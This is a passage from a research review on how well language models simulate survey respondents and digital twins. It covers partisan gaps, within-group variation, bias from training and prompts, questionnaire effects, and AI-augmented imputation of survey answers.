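| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

Here the gap between groups widened and the spread within them narrowed, and both changes raised the share explained. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three models, was the least accurate on every measure. On two other surveys, Qwen and Gemma made the party gap 1.4 to 1.8 times as wide as the real one. Two samples of real people never differed by more than 9 percent on this measure.

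In Wang and colleagues' study, Gemma 4 31B, a close relative of this Gemma model, made the gaps too narrow, at 85 and 64 percent of their real size. The studies compared different groups, so they do not isolate the effect of the party label. Still, they suggest that researchers should expect exaggerated gaps between parties when the prompt names a party, and should not assume that gaps by race or religion will also be too wide. Party labels cannot fully explain the exaggeration, however, because Chen and colleagues' international profiles contained no political information and still produced gaps that were too wide.

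#### Earlier answers and the form of the reply

Chen and colleagues gave the models no earlier answers, while Wang and colleagues gave them eight per person, but this seems to matter little. When Wang and colleagues removed the earlier answers for seven of their models, the median share of differences reproduced fell only from 42 to 40 percent on the Pew survey and from 35 to 34 percent on the other. These figures do not measure the size of the differences, so the earlier answers could still have narrowed the gaps somewhat.

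Asking a model for single answers can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a model gives conservatives a 60 percent chance of agreeing with a statement and liberals a 40 percent chance. If its replies follow these chances, a large sample will show a gap of about 20 points. If it always gives the likelier answer, every conservative agrees and no liberal does, so the gap is 100 points. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found a strong bias of this kind. Repeated requests for one answer often produced little or no variety, and asking directly for a group's distribution generally gave better predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that single answers may also have turned common attitudes into near-unanimous ones in Pew's test of digital twins, which exaggerated differences between subgroups.

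But asking models for probabilities did not reliably solve the problem for Chen and colleagues. It reduced Llama 3.3 70B's median excess in the share explained from 0.136 to 0.054 on the World Values Survey, but raised Sonnet 4.6's from 0.081 to 0.104 on the General Social Survey. Bang and colleagues drew each answer in proportion to the model's probabilities, and the open models they tested still made the party gap too wide.

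### People who agree with their own group too much

Studies agree more about the spread of answers within groups than about the gaps between them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* lists six comparative studies that found less variation in models' answers than in people's. The shortfall is clearest in the variation that a profile leaves unexplained. Suchecki and Florès found about a third as much of this variation in Gemini's answers as in real people's, and less than a fifth as much in GPT-5-mini's. Total variation is a poorer guide because wide gaps between profiles can hide near-unanimity within them. Gemini's answers had more total variation than real people's on six of the fifteen questions.

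Asking a model to estimate the distribution of a whole group's responses can produce the opposite error. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, these estimates made ideological groups, especially liberals, look less united than they are.

Making a model answer more randomly adds variety, but random variation is a poor substitute for the lasting differences between individuals. A real person who is unusually worried about climate change today will probably still be worried next week. To test for this stability, Bang and colleagues compared repeated simulated answers with those of real people who had taken the same survey twice, ten days apart. They tried to add variety with a higher temperature, instructions to avoid party stereotypes, and invented life stories. With these methods, Qwen's simulated people were only 33 to 59 percent as consistent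 as real ones. A researcher who simulated two rounds of the survey would see about twice as much change of opinion as actually occurred.

Bang and colleagues' own method gives each simulated person lasting individual traits. The prompt assigns a level of political engagement, priorities among six values, and issues on which the person is more liberal or conservative than others who share their politics. Simulated people with little interest in politics get more of these differences, as political scientists have observed among real voters. The researchers then make each person's answers more consistent and adjust the totals to match real figures for each party.

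With Qwen, this raised consistency to 95 percent of the human level and kept correlations between opinions on unrelated issues to 1.10 times the real ones. The remaining errors were larger than the differences between two samples of real people, and GPT-6.1 Sol improved only partly. The method can make a simulated group about as varied as a real one, but because it assigns the peculiarities at random, it cannot identify which real Democrats disagree with their party.

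### Right answers from the wrong people

A simulation could have the correct total for every question, the correct gap between groups and the correct spread, and still contain people unlike anyone real. For example, in a survey with two yes-or-no questions, half of the real respondents might answer yes to both and the other half no to both. In the simulation, half might answer yes to the first and no to the second, and the other half the reverse. Each question splits 50/50 in both surveys, but no simulated person gives the same pair of answers as a real one.

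In October 2026, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far models are from producing realistic combinations of answers. They treated a person's answers to 100 questions as one point, and the average disagreement over the questions as the distance between two people. For each real person, they found the nearest simulated one. They took the distance that 95 percent of real people fall within, which stops a few eccentrics from deciding the result, and divided it by the same distance among real people:

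$$\text{coverage gap} = \frac{D_{95}(\text{real person to nearest simulated person})}{D_{95}(\text{real person to nearest other real person})}$$

A value of 1 means the simulation represents real people as well as another human sample would. Higher values mean that some real people have no close counterpart in the simulation.

The researchers tested six models on the American part of the World Values Survey and on the 2024 American National Election Studies. Each model answered one question at a time and could see up to three of the simulated person's previous answers. The comparison methods used no language model. One drew each answer separately from the real percentages, so a simulated person's answers were unrelated. Another also reproduced the real correlations between answers to pairs of questions.

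| How the researchers made the respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Real percentages and real correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Real percentages, every answer drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, corrected to the real percentages | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

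All six models did worse than drawing each answer separately, a method that ignores whether the answers fit together as one person. The comparison favours the simple methods, since the researchers fitted them to the real people being simulated. Correcting the models' percentages in the same way removed much of that advantage, and the models then beat the separate draws. They still did worse than the method that reproduced real correlations, so correct percentages alone were not enough to make the simulated people realistic.

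The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B produced people who were too typical. On the World Values Survey, they were closer to some real person than real people usually are to each other, but many less typical real people had no simulated counterpart. On the Election Studies, many of the people simulated by GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, were unlike any real respondent. Larger models and longer answer histories often helped, but every setting tested did worse than the method that used real correlations.

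Simulating more people improved coverage only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three open models still had coverage gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on a subset of the World Values Survey, while the separate draws reached 1.00.

Other studies have found that simulated people's opinions are too easy to predict from one another. Suchecki and Florès estimated that real people's answers to their fifteen questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions and the models' answers along about five. In the three surveys that Bang and colleagues simulated, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people. The simulations therefore had too few people with unusual mixtures of views, such as a Republican who wants action on climate change but opposes spending on infrastructure. This may not affect a poll that reports each question separately,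 but a campaign looking for voters with an unusual mixture of views would underestimate their number, even if the simulation had the right percentage for each issue.

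## Where do these errors come from?

Errors can enter a simulation through the text a model learned from, the later training that turns it into an assistant, the persona prompt, or the questionnaire. Researchers can vary a prompt or a questionnaire, so the evidence about those two is mostly experimental. But they can rarely retrain a large model on different text, so they have to infer the effects of training from released models.

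### Training text

People rarely state their race, class or gender when they write online. Text that does name a group may be written by outsiders, so a model told to answer as a blind person may answer as sighted people imagine a blind person would. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this idea with 3,200 participants. It covered 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together.

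Some participants answered as members of their own group, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models then answered for the same groups in free text. The researchers used six measures of similarity to check whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

One question was what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, with 48 comparisons per group, this was true in 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15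 for white people. GPT-4's answer about immigration as a person with impaired vision included "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The pattern did not appear when the task was to judge or reword short texts.

Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" usually brought the simulated answers for Black people closer to those of real Black people. This supports the explanation, because online text includes its author's name more often than the author's race. But the study compared answers and did not examine the training text, so its evidence about the cause is indirect. It also had no groups defined by class, so it can't show whether models describe poor people as outsiders see them.

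Base models, which have not had the later training, already lean toward some groups, so that training can't be the original source of the lean. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with 971 people who had rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets or the offensiveness of Reddit comments. The models included eleven pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. With no demographic profile in the prompt, every model came closest to the ratings of people with a college degree, and all the base models matched white people better than Black or Asian people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average gap between the scores for white and Black people was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned ones.

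A group can also look well represented because its answers are evenly split, regardless of the training text. Suppose a model splits 50/50 on every yes-or-no question. It will be 5 points off for a group that splits 55/45 and 30 points off for one that splits 80/20, even if it has learned nothing about either. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) found that 43 models consistently seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly split. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their own results with a measure that ignores how evenly the answers are spread, and their ordering of the groups held up.

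Manual workers are underrepresented among the people that models invent, as they are in books, which also suggests that training text influences the models' errors. This explanation is plausible and has some support, but nobody has traced a wrong survey answer back to the text that produced it.

### Training after pretraining

All four models in the study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson gave less varied answers than people did. In 100 replies, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five positions on a scale. The researchers blame pretraining for rewarding the likeliest text, but this explanation is doubtful. Suppose 60 percent of writers continue a sentence with "yes" and 40 percent with "no". If a model gives "yes" a probability of *q*, its average penalty in pretraining is

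$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

This is smallest when *q* is 0.6, so pretraining rewards the model for matching the split between the writers rather than for choosing "yes" every time.

Later training can have that effect. Developers often train models on judgements of which of two replies is better, and a model that earns more for "yes" does best by always saying it. A common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. The best possible result for the model is then

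$$q_k \propto p_k \exp(r_k/\beta)$$

Here *p* is the original probability of answer *k*, *r* is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If "yes" starts at 60 percent and earns one point more than "no", then with a β of 0.25 its probability rises to almost 99 percent, and the model gives a majority view as if nearly everyone held it.

Comparisons of base and tuned models show this narrowing. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 14B on 200 questions, asking each one ten times. The base model gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers per question and the tuned model 3.58. These were factual questions, on which less variety can be an improvement, but Occhipinti and colleagues found the same narrowing in subjective ratings. On a scale from 0 (all probability on one rating) to 1 (probability spread evenly over all five), base models averaged 0.92 and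 tuned models 0.27.

Training on survey data does not always restore the variety of real people's answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), GPT-4o and a version of Tulu 3 70B trained on the World Values Survey each showed no variation in their answers to one question that divided real people.

The narrowing makes simulations less accurate on some questions but not others. In the SimBench tests by Hu and colleagues, base models were more accurate on questions where people disagreed more, while tuned models were less accurate. A tuned model is therefore better suited to questions where nearly everyone agrees.

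Tuning may also affect how well a model uses a demographic profile. In the rating study, adding a profile brought 10 of 11 base models closer to the answers of the people described. Among the 12 tuned models, it helped five, made no difference to two and made five worse. But the tuned models were more accurate without a profile, so a base model that improves more with one may still be further from the real answers.

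Base models have practical drawbacks too. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that they gave far more unusable replies, such as ones that ignored the requested format or listed several options. Their extra variety can also be unrealistic. On one question in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, their answers varied more than those of real respondents.

There is strong evidence that later training narrows models' answers. There is less evidence that it makes models worse at representing particular groups, and most of it comes from one study of text ratings. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) points out that most studies of overly similar personas tested only tuned models, so they had no base model for comparison. Suchecki and Florès call later training a plausible but unproven cause of the uniformity they found.

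### Details added by a model

Researchers may try to make simulated people more varied by having a model write fuller descriptions of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, using about a million personas from six open models. The simplest personas contained only census facts such as age, sex, race and state. The models added income and occupation to the next set, then political views and hobbies, and finally wrote free descriptions.

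The more the models wrote about each simulated person, the further the simulated votes moved from the real ones. In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, using census facts alone gave the most accurate map. When the model described people freely, every state voted Democratic. The results for 2016 and 2020 shifted in the same direction, although the models had probably seen the real results in training. Telling the models to be neutral made no substantial difference.

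The errors may come from the descriptions, which became more positive as they grew longer. They contained many words such as "love", "proud" and "community" but few signs of hardship. This omission could matter especially for simulations of poor people, whose answers about bills or healthcare may depend on such hardship. Li and colleagues did not test this separately.

Model-written stories can still help under other conditions. Moon and colleagues made simulated answers more accurate by using backstories written by a base model and matched to real survey participants.

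### How the prompt describes a person

The same facts about a person can produce different answers when they are worded differently. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave five models nine kinds of persona prompt. Some addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some used the third person, and some presented the facts as an interview. The prompts also indicated race and gender in different ways, including through titles and surnames such as "Ms. Garcia".

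Names and interview-style prompts both reduced stereotyped language in the personas' self-descriptions. In one especially strong case, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8 percent of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English when the English prompt began "Think of" and named the group outright. With the interview format, it wrote none of them in another language.

The effect on survey answers was smaller. For OLMo 2 7B, the most accurate model, the average distance from real answers to 100 Pew questions was 0.14 with most prompts, compared with 0.25 for random answers. It fell to 0.12 when an interview stated the person's race and gender, but using a surname did not reduce it. A name can also bring unwanted associations, as when a model assumed a surname common among Black Americans belonged to a Frenchman.

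Better wording does not solve what Suchecki and Florès call over-determination, in which the persona determines a simulated answer far more than it determines a real person's answer. The models' answers mostly reflected what is typical of a profile and little that is particular to the individual. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for each profile, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. Gemini's answers correlated at only 0.28 with those of the person described. GPT-5-mini gave similar results.

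Repeating the questions did not restore the missing differences between individuals. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each persona, the variation between its replies was only 12 percent of the variation among real people that the profiles did not explain.

Part of the pattern may come from the prompt, which always listed the person's values last, just before the question. That order could have contributed to the heavy weight the models gave to values. Suchecki and Florès did not try other orders.

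### Whom demographic prompting helps

In the rating study by Occhipinti and colleagues, demographic profiles improved tuned models' match with the ratings of white people, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree. They worsened it for Asian people, women, people with a graduate degree and, most of all, Black people. The match worsened mainly in ratings of offensiveness, which the table shows on a scale from 0 to 1.

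| Group | Real group's difference from the overall average | Change in tuned models' ratings after adding the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Real women rated the comments almost exactly as the average person did, but the models rated the comments as more offensive when given a female profile. A Black profile shifted the models' ratings in the right direction, but by about 50 percent too much. The more a profile raised the ratings, the further it moved them from real people's answers.

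A profile can also improve accuracy for the wrong reason. Without one, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 on average, compared with 0.58). Most profiles raised the ratings, bringing them closer to people's, but fewer than half moved them in the direction the group actually differed. A researcher who checks only whether a profile reduces error could mistake this general correction for knowledge of the group.

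These results may not carry over to opinion surveys. In the Pew test by Lutz and colleagues, the models were most accurate for Black personas and least for white ones. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that a persona needs attributes that correlate with the answer. For example, a person's gender will add little to a simulation of a question on which women and men agree.

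### Replacing labels with life histories

If short profiles make simulated people too typical of their groups, adding information about their lives might make them more distinct. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first demonstrated the problem for class. They divided 2,000 World Values Survey respondents into three groups by income, education, household finances and self-described class, then had Llama 3.1 8B answer for each person.

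A silhouette score measures how distinct groups are. It is near 1 when they form separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The score for classes was −0.02 among the real people and 0.19 among the simulated ones, so the simulated classes were partly distinct even though the real ones overlapped almost completely.

The researchers' remedy, LifeMem, uses a British survey that has followed the same people for years. For each question, it adds to the prompt five relevant events from the person's earlier answers. It also trains a small add-on to the model for each person and updates it after every survey round. The table shows how far the spread within simulated groups was from the real spread, so lower numbers are better.

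| Model | Demographic profile | Instructions against stereotypes | Random life events | LifeMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.407 | 0.343 | 0.289 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.362 | 0.395 | 0.316 | 0.228 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.303 | 0.252 |

LifeMem reduced the error by 25 to 37 percent compared with a demographic profile. Prompts with random events produced a third to a half of that improvement, so some of the gain probably came from more varied prompts rather than from knowledge of the person. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes made two of the three worse. The test covered only 100 people and three small models.

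### The questionnaire

Some errors have nothing to do with the person described. Many models favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Suppose a model chooses option A 70 percent of the time, regardless of its content. If A is "yes", the simulated poll result is 70 percent yes. If the researcher swaps the options, the result is 30 percent yes. Averaging the two gives 50 percent, which looks balanced but contains no information about the public.

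Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern on 25 questions from an American census survey. All the models favoured the letter A, and when the researchers randomised the order of the options, the answers moved towards an even split. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a small model, by about a fifth of the scale. The order of options also affects people's answers, but usually much less.

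A recent model was less sensitive to option order but still inaccurate. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6 Sol's answers to seven policy questions differed from the public's by an average of 31 points when the options were in their original order and 33 points when they were shuffled. On housing, 98.8 percent of its personas put dedicated housing supply among their top two choices, compared with 33.7 percent of people, an error too large for option order to explain.

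The order of the questions also affects the answers. Kim and Cho had Gemini 3.5 Flash repeat their Korean questionnaire. Up to 14 percent of personas changed their answer to a given question when the questions stayed in the same order, and up to 32 percent did when the order was random. Randomizing the order reduced the average error only from 16.8 to 14.8 points, so question order accounted for little of the error.

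The answer format can cause simulated people never to choose some options. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* tested questions that let respondents tick several options. In 66 of 128 combinations of a model and an option across three surveys, none of up to 500 simulated people ticked the option. Two of five models produced no Americans who had visited an emergency room, although 22.1 percent of real respondents had. Two of three models produced no Germans who named immigration as an important issue, although 23 percent of real Germans did.

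A model that always gives the most likely answer will report zero visits even if it correctly gives every persona a 22 percent chance of one. When the researcher asked for the probability of each option instead, none of the 128 came out at zero, but this was almost guaranteed because any probability above zero counts. A more useful result is that the average error fell by 4.5 to 7.3 points on the two surveys that let respondents tick any number of options.

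Probabilities caused a different problem on the German survey, which let people choose no more than two answers. Two models gave probabilities that added up to more than 600 percent, while real people's choices added up to 192 percent. The models' estimates were worse than the ticked answers until the researcher scaled them down to fit the two-answer limit.

These studies provide the clearest evidence of a cause because they changed the format while keeping the model and the personas the same. Even small changes in the instructions can change a model's answers. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier work in which telling a model to take a clear stance changed the option it chose.

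### Effects with no human counterpart

*Plausible but Not Valid* changed one fact in a persona at a time. It also shows which effects appear in the simulated answers but not in the real ones, which came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about their work.

Changing the simulated person's education moved the answers by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.44 among the real employees. The human figure is uncertain because only 15 employees had stopped at secondary education. Changing the person's gender moved the answers by an average of only 0.06 standard deviations. The human data did not support this effect, but it is too small to explain the large errors about groups in other studies.

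Relationships between answers were stronger in the simulated data than in the human data. Among the employees, people with better attitudes to change were more engaged at work, and engaged people rated their own performance higher. This indirect effect was 0.16 for the employees and between 0.69 and 1.19 in five models. The researchers also tested seven indirect relationships that were absent from the human data, and four were significant in the simulated data.

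The researchers suggest that a model may treat a persona as simply "hardworking" and then answer every question about work favourably, though they did not test this hypothesis. Real employees can be engaged but bad at a task, or good at a job that bores them.

### Do larger models solve the problem?

The results are mixed on whether more capable models simulate people more accurately. Wang, Shan and Ku found that larger models reproduced more of the real differences between groups, but Chen and colleagues found no such advantage for the more capable of two Claude models. *Plausible but Not Valid* scored models from 0 to 1 on their resemblance to the human data. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.74, while the larger GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5 both scored 0.61.

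A larger model can contain more knowledge and still simulate people badly. In the Pew test by Lutz and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B was good at identifying the most common answer, but in 88 percent of cases it gave one option a probability above 99.9 percent. Its distributions were therefore further from the real ones than random answers were, and the much smaller OLMo 2 7B did better.

Occhipinti and colleagues separate two kinds of error in their rating task. A model's rating of a text can be wrong for every group, or it can miss how one group's view differs from the others'. Larger tuned models matched people's ratings better overall, with a correlation of 0.85 between log size and accuracy. But across all 23 models, the correlation between size and the benefit of adding a demographic profile was only 0.016.

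## Does giving the model a person's real survey answers help?

People with the same age, income and education often disagree, so a model can't infer each person's views from a demographic profile alone, but it might be able to from their answers to other questions. In an AI-augmented survey, a model uses real respondents' answers to estimate answers they did not give. Some kinds of missing answers are harder to estimate than others.

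- **A skipped answer.** One respondent left a question blank, but others answered it in the same year.
- **A missing year.** The survey left the question out that year but included it in others.
- **A new question.** The survey has never included it, so the model has only the wording and people's answers to other questions.

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) tested all three tasks on the General Social Survey, using 68,846 Americans' answers to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021. It reduced every question to two options, such as agree and disagree.

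### How the system represents people, questions and years

Kim and Lee's system describes each question, person and year with a list of 50 numbers. The numbers for questions come from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model from 2023, and questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The numbers for people start out random, and training adjusts them to fit each person's known answers, so people with similar beliefs end up with similar lists. Training produces the lists for years in the same way. It also uses people's party and political ideology, but not their education, income or race, because adding demographics made little difference.

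The system then has to combine the three lists. Adding up separate effects for the person and the question would not work. A conservative may be more likely than a liberal to agree that taxes are too high, but less likely to agree that welfare spending is too low, so the effect of the person depends on the question. The system therefore joins the lists into one long list, *x*₀, and multiplies its entries in a series of "cross layers":

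$$x_{l+1} = x_0 \odot (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l$$

Here *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Three of these layers, followed by three ordinary ones, produce the probability that the person agrees.

Kim and Lee count this as a form of fine-tuning, but the training changes only the parts added to the language model, Alpaca. Alpaca supplies the meaning of the questions, and the survey supplies everything about the people and the years.

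### Accuracy on the three tasks

Kim and Lee hid about a tenth of the data at a time and had the system predict it, until they had covered all the data. They hid single answers for the first task, all answers to a question in one year for the second, and every answer ever given to a question for the third.

| What is missing | AUC for individual answers | National estimates within 5 points of the real share |
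|---|---|---|
| A skipped answer | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| A missing year | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| A new question | 0.701 | 17.5% |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "agree" answer received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1. By this measure, the system was only moderately worse on new questions, but about two thirds of its national estimates were off by more than 10 points.

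The AUC also overstates how well the system distinguishes between individuals. Suppose half of the answers concern a statement that 90 percent of people agree with, and the other half concern one that 20 percent agree with. A model that predicts those two percentages for everyone has an AUC of 0.85, even though it uses no information about any individual.

Kim and Lee measured the contribution of each list by shuffling it. For missing years, giving each respondent somebody else's list reduced the AUC from 0.857 to 0.720, so people's own answers help. (The paper reports more than one value for this task, so 0.857 differs slightly from the figure in the table.) Shuffling the questions reduced the AUC to 0.509, almost chance, while shuffling the years hardly mattered. Even with the wrong person's list, the system ranked answers to familiar questions slightly better than it ranked answers to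 new questions with the right person's list.

### When is a language model needed?

Kim and Lee's language model system predicted skipped answers only slightly better than matrix factorization, an older method that finds patterns in a table of people and questions without using the questions' wording. The system's AUC was 0.868, compared with 0.856 for matrix factorization. Its advantage was larger for missing years, with an AUC of 0.862 compared with 0.807.

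A simple trend line can estimate national opinion more accurately than Kim and Lee's system. Across all the missing years, the best trend line was off by 3.0 points on average and the system by 3.8. But a trend line needs data from at least two other years, and three fifths of the General Social Survey's questions have been asked only once. With data from one other year, the system was off by 5.1 points. With two, it was off by 4.7 points and the best trend line by 5.5. The system is therefore most useful for questions that have been asked only once or twice.

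Surveys often drop a whole set of related questions at once, which could make real gaps harder to fill than random ones. Kim and Lee tested this by hiding entire sets, and 72.8 percent of the estimates were still within 5 points. Estimates also had a correlation of 0.96 or 0.97 with the real results even when the nearest real data was at least eight years away.

The researchers also compared the estimates with polls by other organisations. In 624 cases where the General Social Survey had not asked a question that year, the estimates differed from the other polls by 12.0 points on average. When the survey had asked the same question as the other polls, its results differed from theirs by 11.2 points. The estimates were almost as close to the outside polls as real results were, but polls differ so much from one another that this comparison would not reveal an error of a few points.

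One estimated trend is support for same-sex marriage back to 1972, although the General Social Survey asked the question in that exact wording only from 2006 to 2018. The estimates follow the gradual rise in support in 16 outside polls from 1992 to 2015, but those polls start too late to confirm the estimates for the 1970s and 1980s.

### Which people are harder to predict?

Kim and Lee's system was less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes on all three tasks. For missing years, the AUC was 0.028 lower for people who had not finished high school than for those with a graduate degree, and 0.013 lower for the lowest income bracket than for the highest. These differences are small. The education gap means that, out of 1,000 pairs of questions where a person agreed with one and not the other, the system orders about 28 more pairs correctly for someone with a graduate degree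 than for someone who did not finish high school.

The system was also less accurate for racial minorities than for white people, and for independents than for strong partisans.

Label-following cannot explain the gaps by education, income and race, because the system never received those labels. People with less education may give answers that are harder to predict from their other answers, in which case a method without a language model might have the same weakness. The system tended to predict opinions better when they were more closely tied to political ideology, which may help explain the result for independents. But this tie accounted for only about 5 percent of the differences in accuracy between questions.

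The system reproduced the differences between groups much better than most persona prompts do, particularly between levels of education and between political camps. However, it still made the members of most groups too similar to one another.

### Would a newer model do better?

Alpaca is now several generations old. A newer model would probably help most with new questions, where the system depends on the language model to relate each one to questions people have answered. On that task, the AUC rose from 0.573 with RoBERTa-large, the smallest language model tested, to 0.661 with GPT-J-6B and 0.701 with Alpaca.

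A more capable model does not make up for missing survey data. Kim and Lee gave GPT-4o people's demographics and their answers to the ten questions most closely related to the one being predicted. GPT-4o got 70.3 percent of skipped answers right in the 2018 survey, compared with 78.7 percent for the Alpaca system. GPT-4o could draw on each person's record, but it had not trained on other people's answers to the question being predicted.

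On new questions, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the system, at 70.3 percent to 67.2. Even this comparison favours GPT-4o, because identifying the ten questions most closely related to a given question requires real answers to it, which nobody has when the question is really new.

The advantage of training also helps explain why earlier answers added so little in the experiments by Wang, Shan and Ku. Their regression had learned from other people's answers how responses to the earlier questions were related to responses to the new one, but the language models' prompts didn't include this information.

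### Digital twins built from interviews and long questionnaires

Most digital twins are models with one person's record in the prompt, like GPT-4o in this comparison. Toubia (2025) suggests that a panel of faithful twins could capture more of the differences between people than generic personas do. This depends on whether models use the longer record well.

Interviews provide the most favourable evidence. In a study by Park and colleagues, an AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans for two hours each. A model then answered the General Social Survey from each person's transcript, which ran to about 6,500 words. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which describes a dataset for building twins, cites the study's early headline result that the twins predicted people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann,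 2026) gives later figures of 0.83 for twins given the interview, 0.86 for twins given the interview and survey answers, and 0.74 for personas given only demographics.

These scores are less impressive than they sound, because a twin given only demographics already scores 0.74. A score of 1 would match the person's own consistency. The interview closes about a third of the gap between the two, and adding survey answers brings that to not quite half.

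Long questionnaires have been less successful. The Twin-2K-500 dataset covers 2,058 Americans, who answered more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Peng and colleagues (2025) used it to build twins and tested them in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Kinzinger and Hartmann report the results:

| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
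| None (random answers) | 0.629 |
| An empty persona | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| The full record | 0.748 |

Hundreds of survey answers therefore added almost no accuracy beyond what 14 demographic facts provided. The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so even random answers score 0.629. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one point out of a possible six and scores 0.833. Staying near the middle of the scale also scores well, so this measure may miss some of what a full record adds.

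The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones measures how well the twins' answers rank people in the right order. With the full record, it averaged only 0.197. The twins' answers also varied less than the real ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's own twins did better. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed people for 41 years and contains more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. Three open models answered 183 other questions from the panel on behalf of 500 participants. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, at 78.8 percent, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, at 0.590.

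The two studies are hard to compare because their questions differed. The German panel covers subjects such as work, family, household equipment and use of time, and its twins answered questions from the same survey that supplied their records. If a record shows that someone is retired, a model can easily infer other facts about their working life. Peng and colleagues tested their twins on new experiments, for which the records contained fewer such clues. Wang, Shan and Ku also found that models preserved differences in people's circumstances better than differences in their attitudes.

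In the German study, all three models were more accurate when the prompt gave a person's full record as raw questions and answers rather than as a written summary. Including more of the person's answers helped, but each addition helped less. Having the model reason before it answered improved its ranking of people but did not make its answers more accurate.

*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), a Stanford working paper, similarly found that models made better predictions from detailed information about people than from demographics alone. The paper predicted people's incomes and how much they would have to be paid to give up various digital and traditional goods. Fine-tuning improved the predictions further, as did retrieval, which finds relevant data and adds it to the prompt. Changing the model's temperature or the style of prompt made little difference. Even with the extra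 information, accuracy varied between demographic groups.

### Twins in opinion polls

Tests by polling organisations have been less favourable. In September 2026, Pew Research Center compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality polls. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Researchers find the same faults in respondents made from demographics alone, so basing a simulation on real individuals does not reliably remove them.

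The result for Black adults resembles Kim and Lee's, but the result for Republicans does not, since Kim and Lee's system was more accurate for strong partisans than for independents. This may be because their system learned from the survey itself how partisans answer, while a prompted twin depends more on what the model already associates with Republicans.

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and therefore benefits when simulations fail, has run four experiments. In the second, *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested whether more facts about real respondents would help by adding their voting histories and their real opinions of Donald Trump's tariffs to the prompts. They also switched to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning. The simulation became more accurate on which party people would support in the 2026 midterm elections, but less accurate on approval of Trump.

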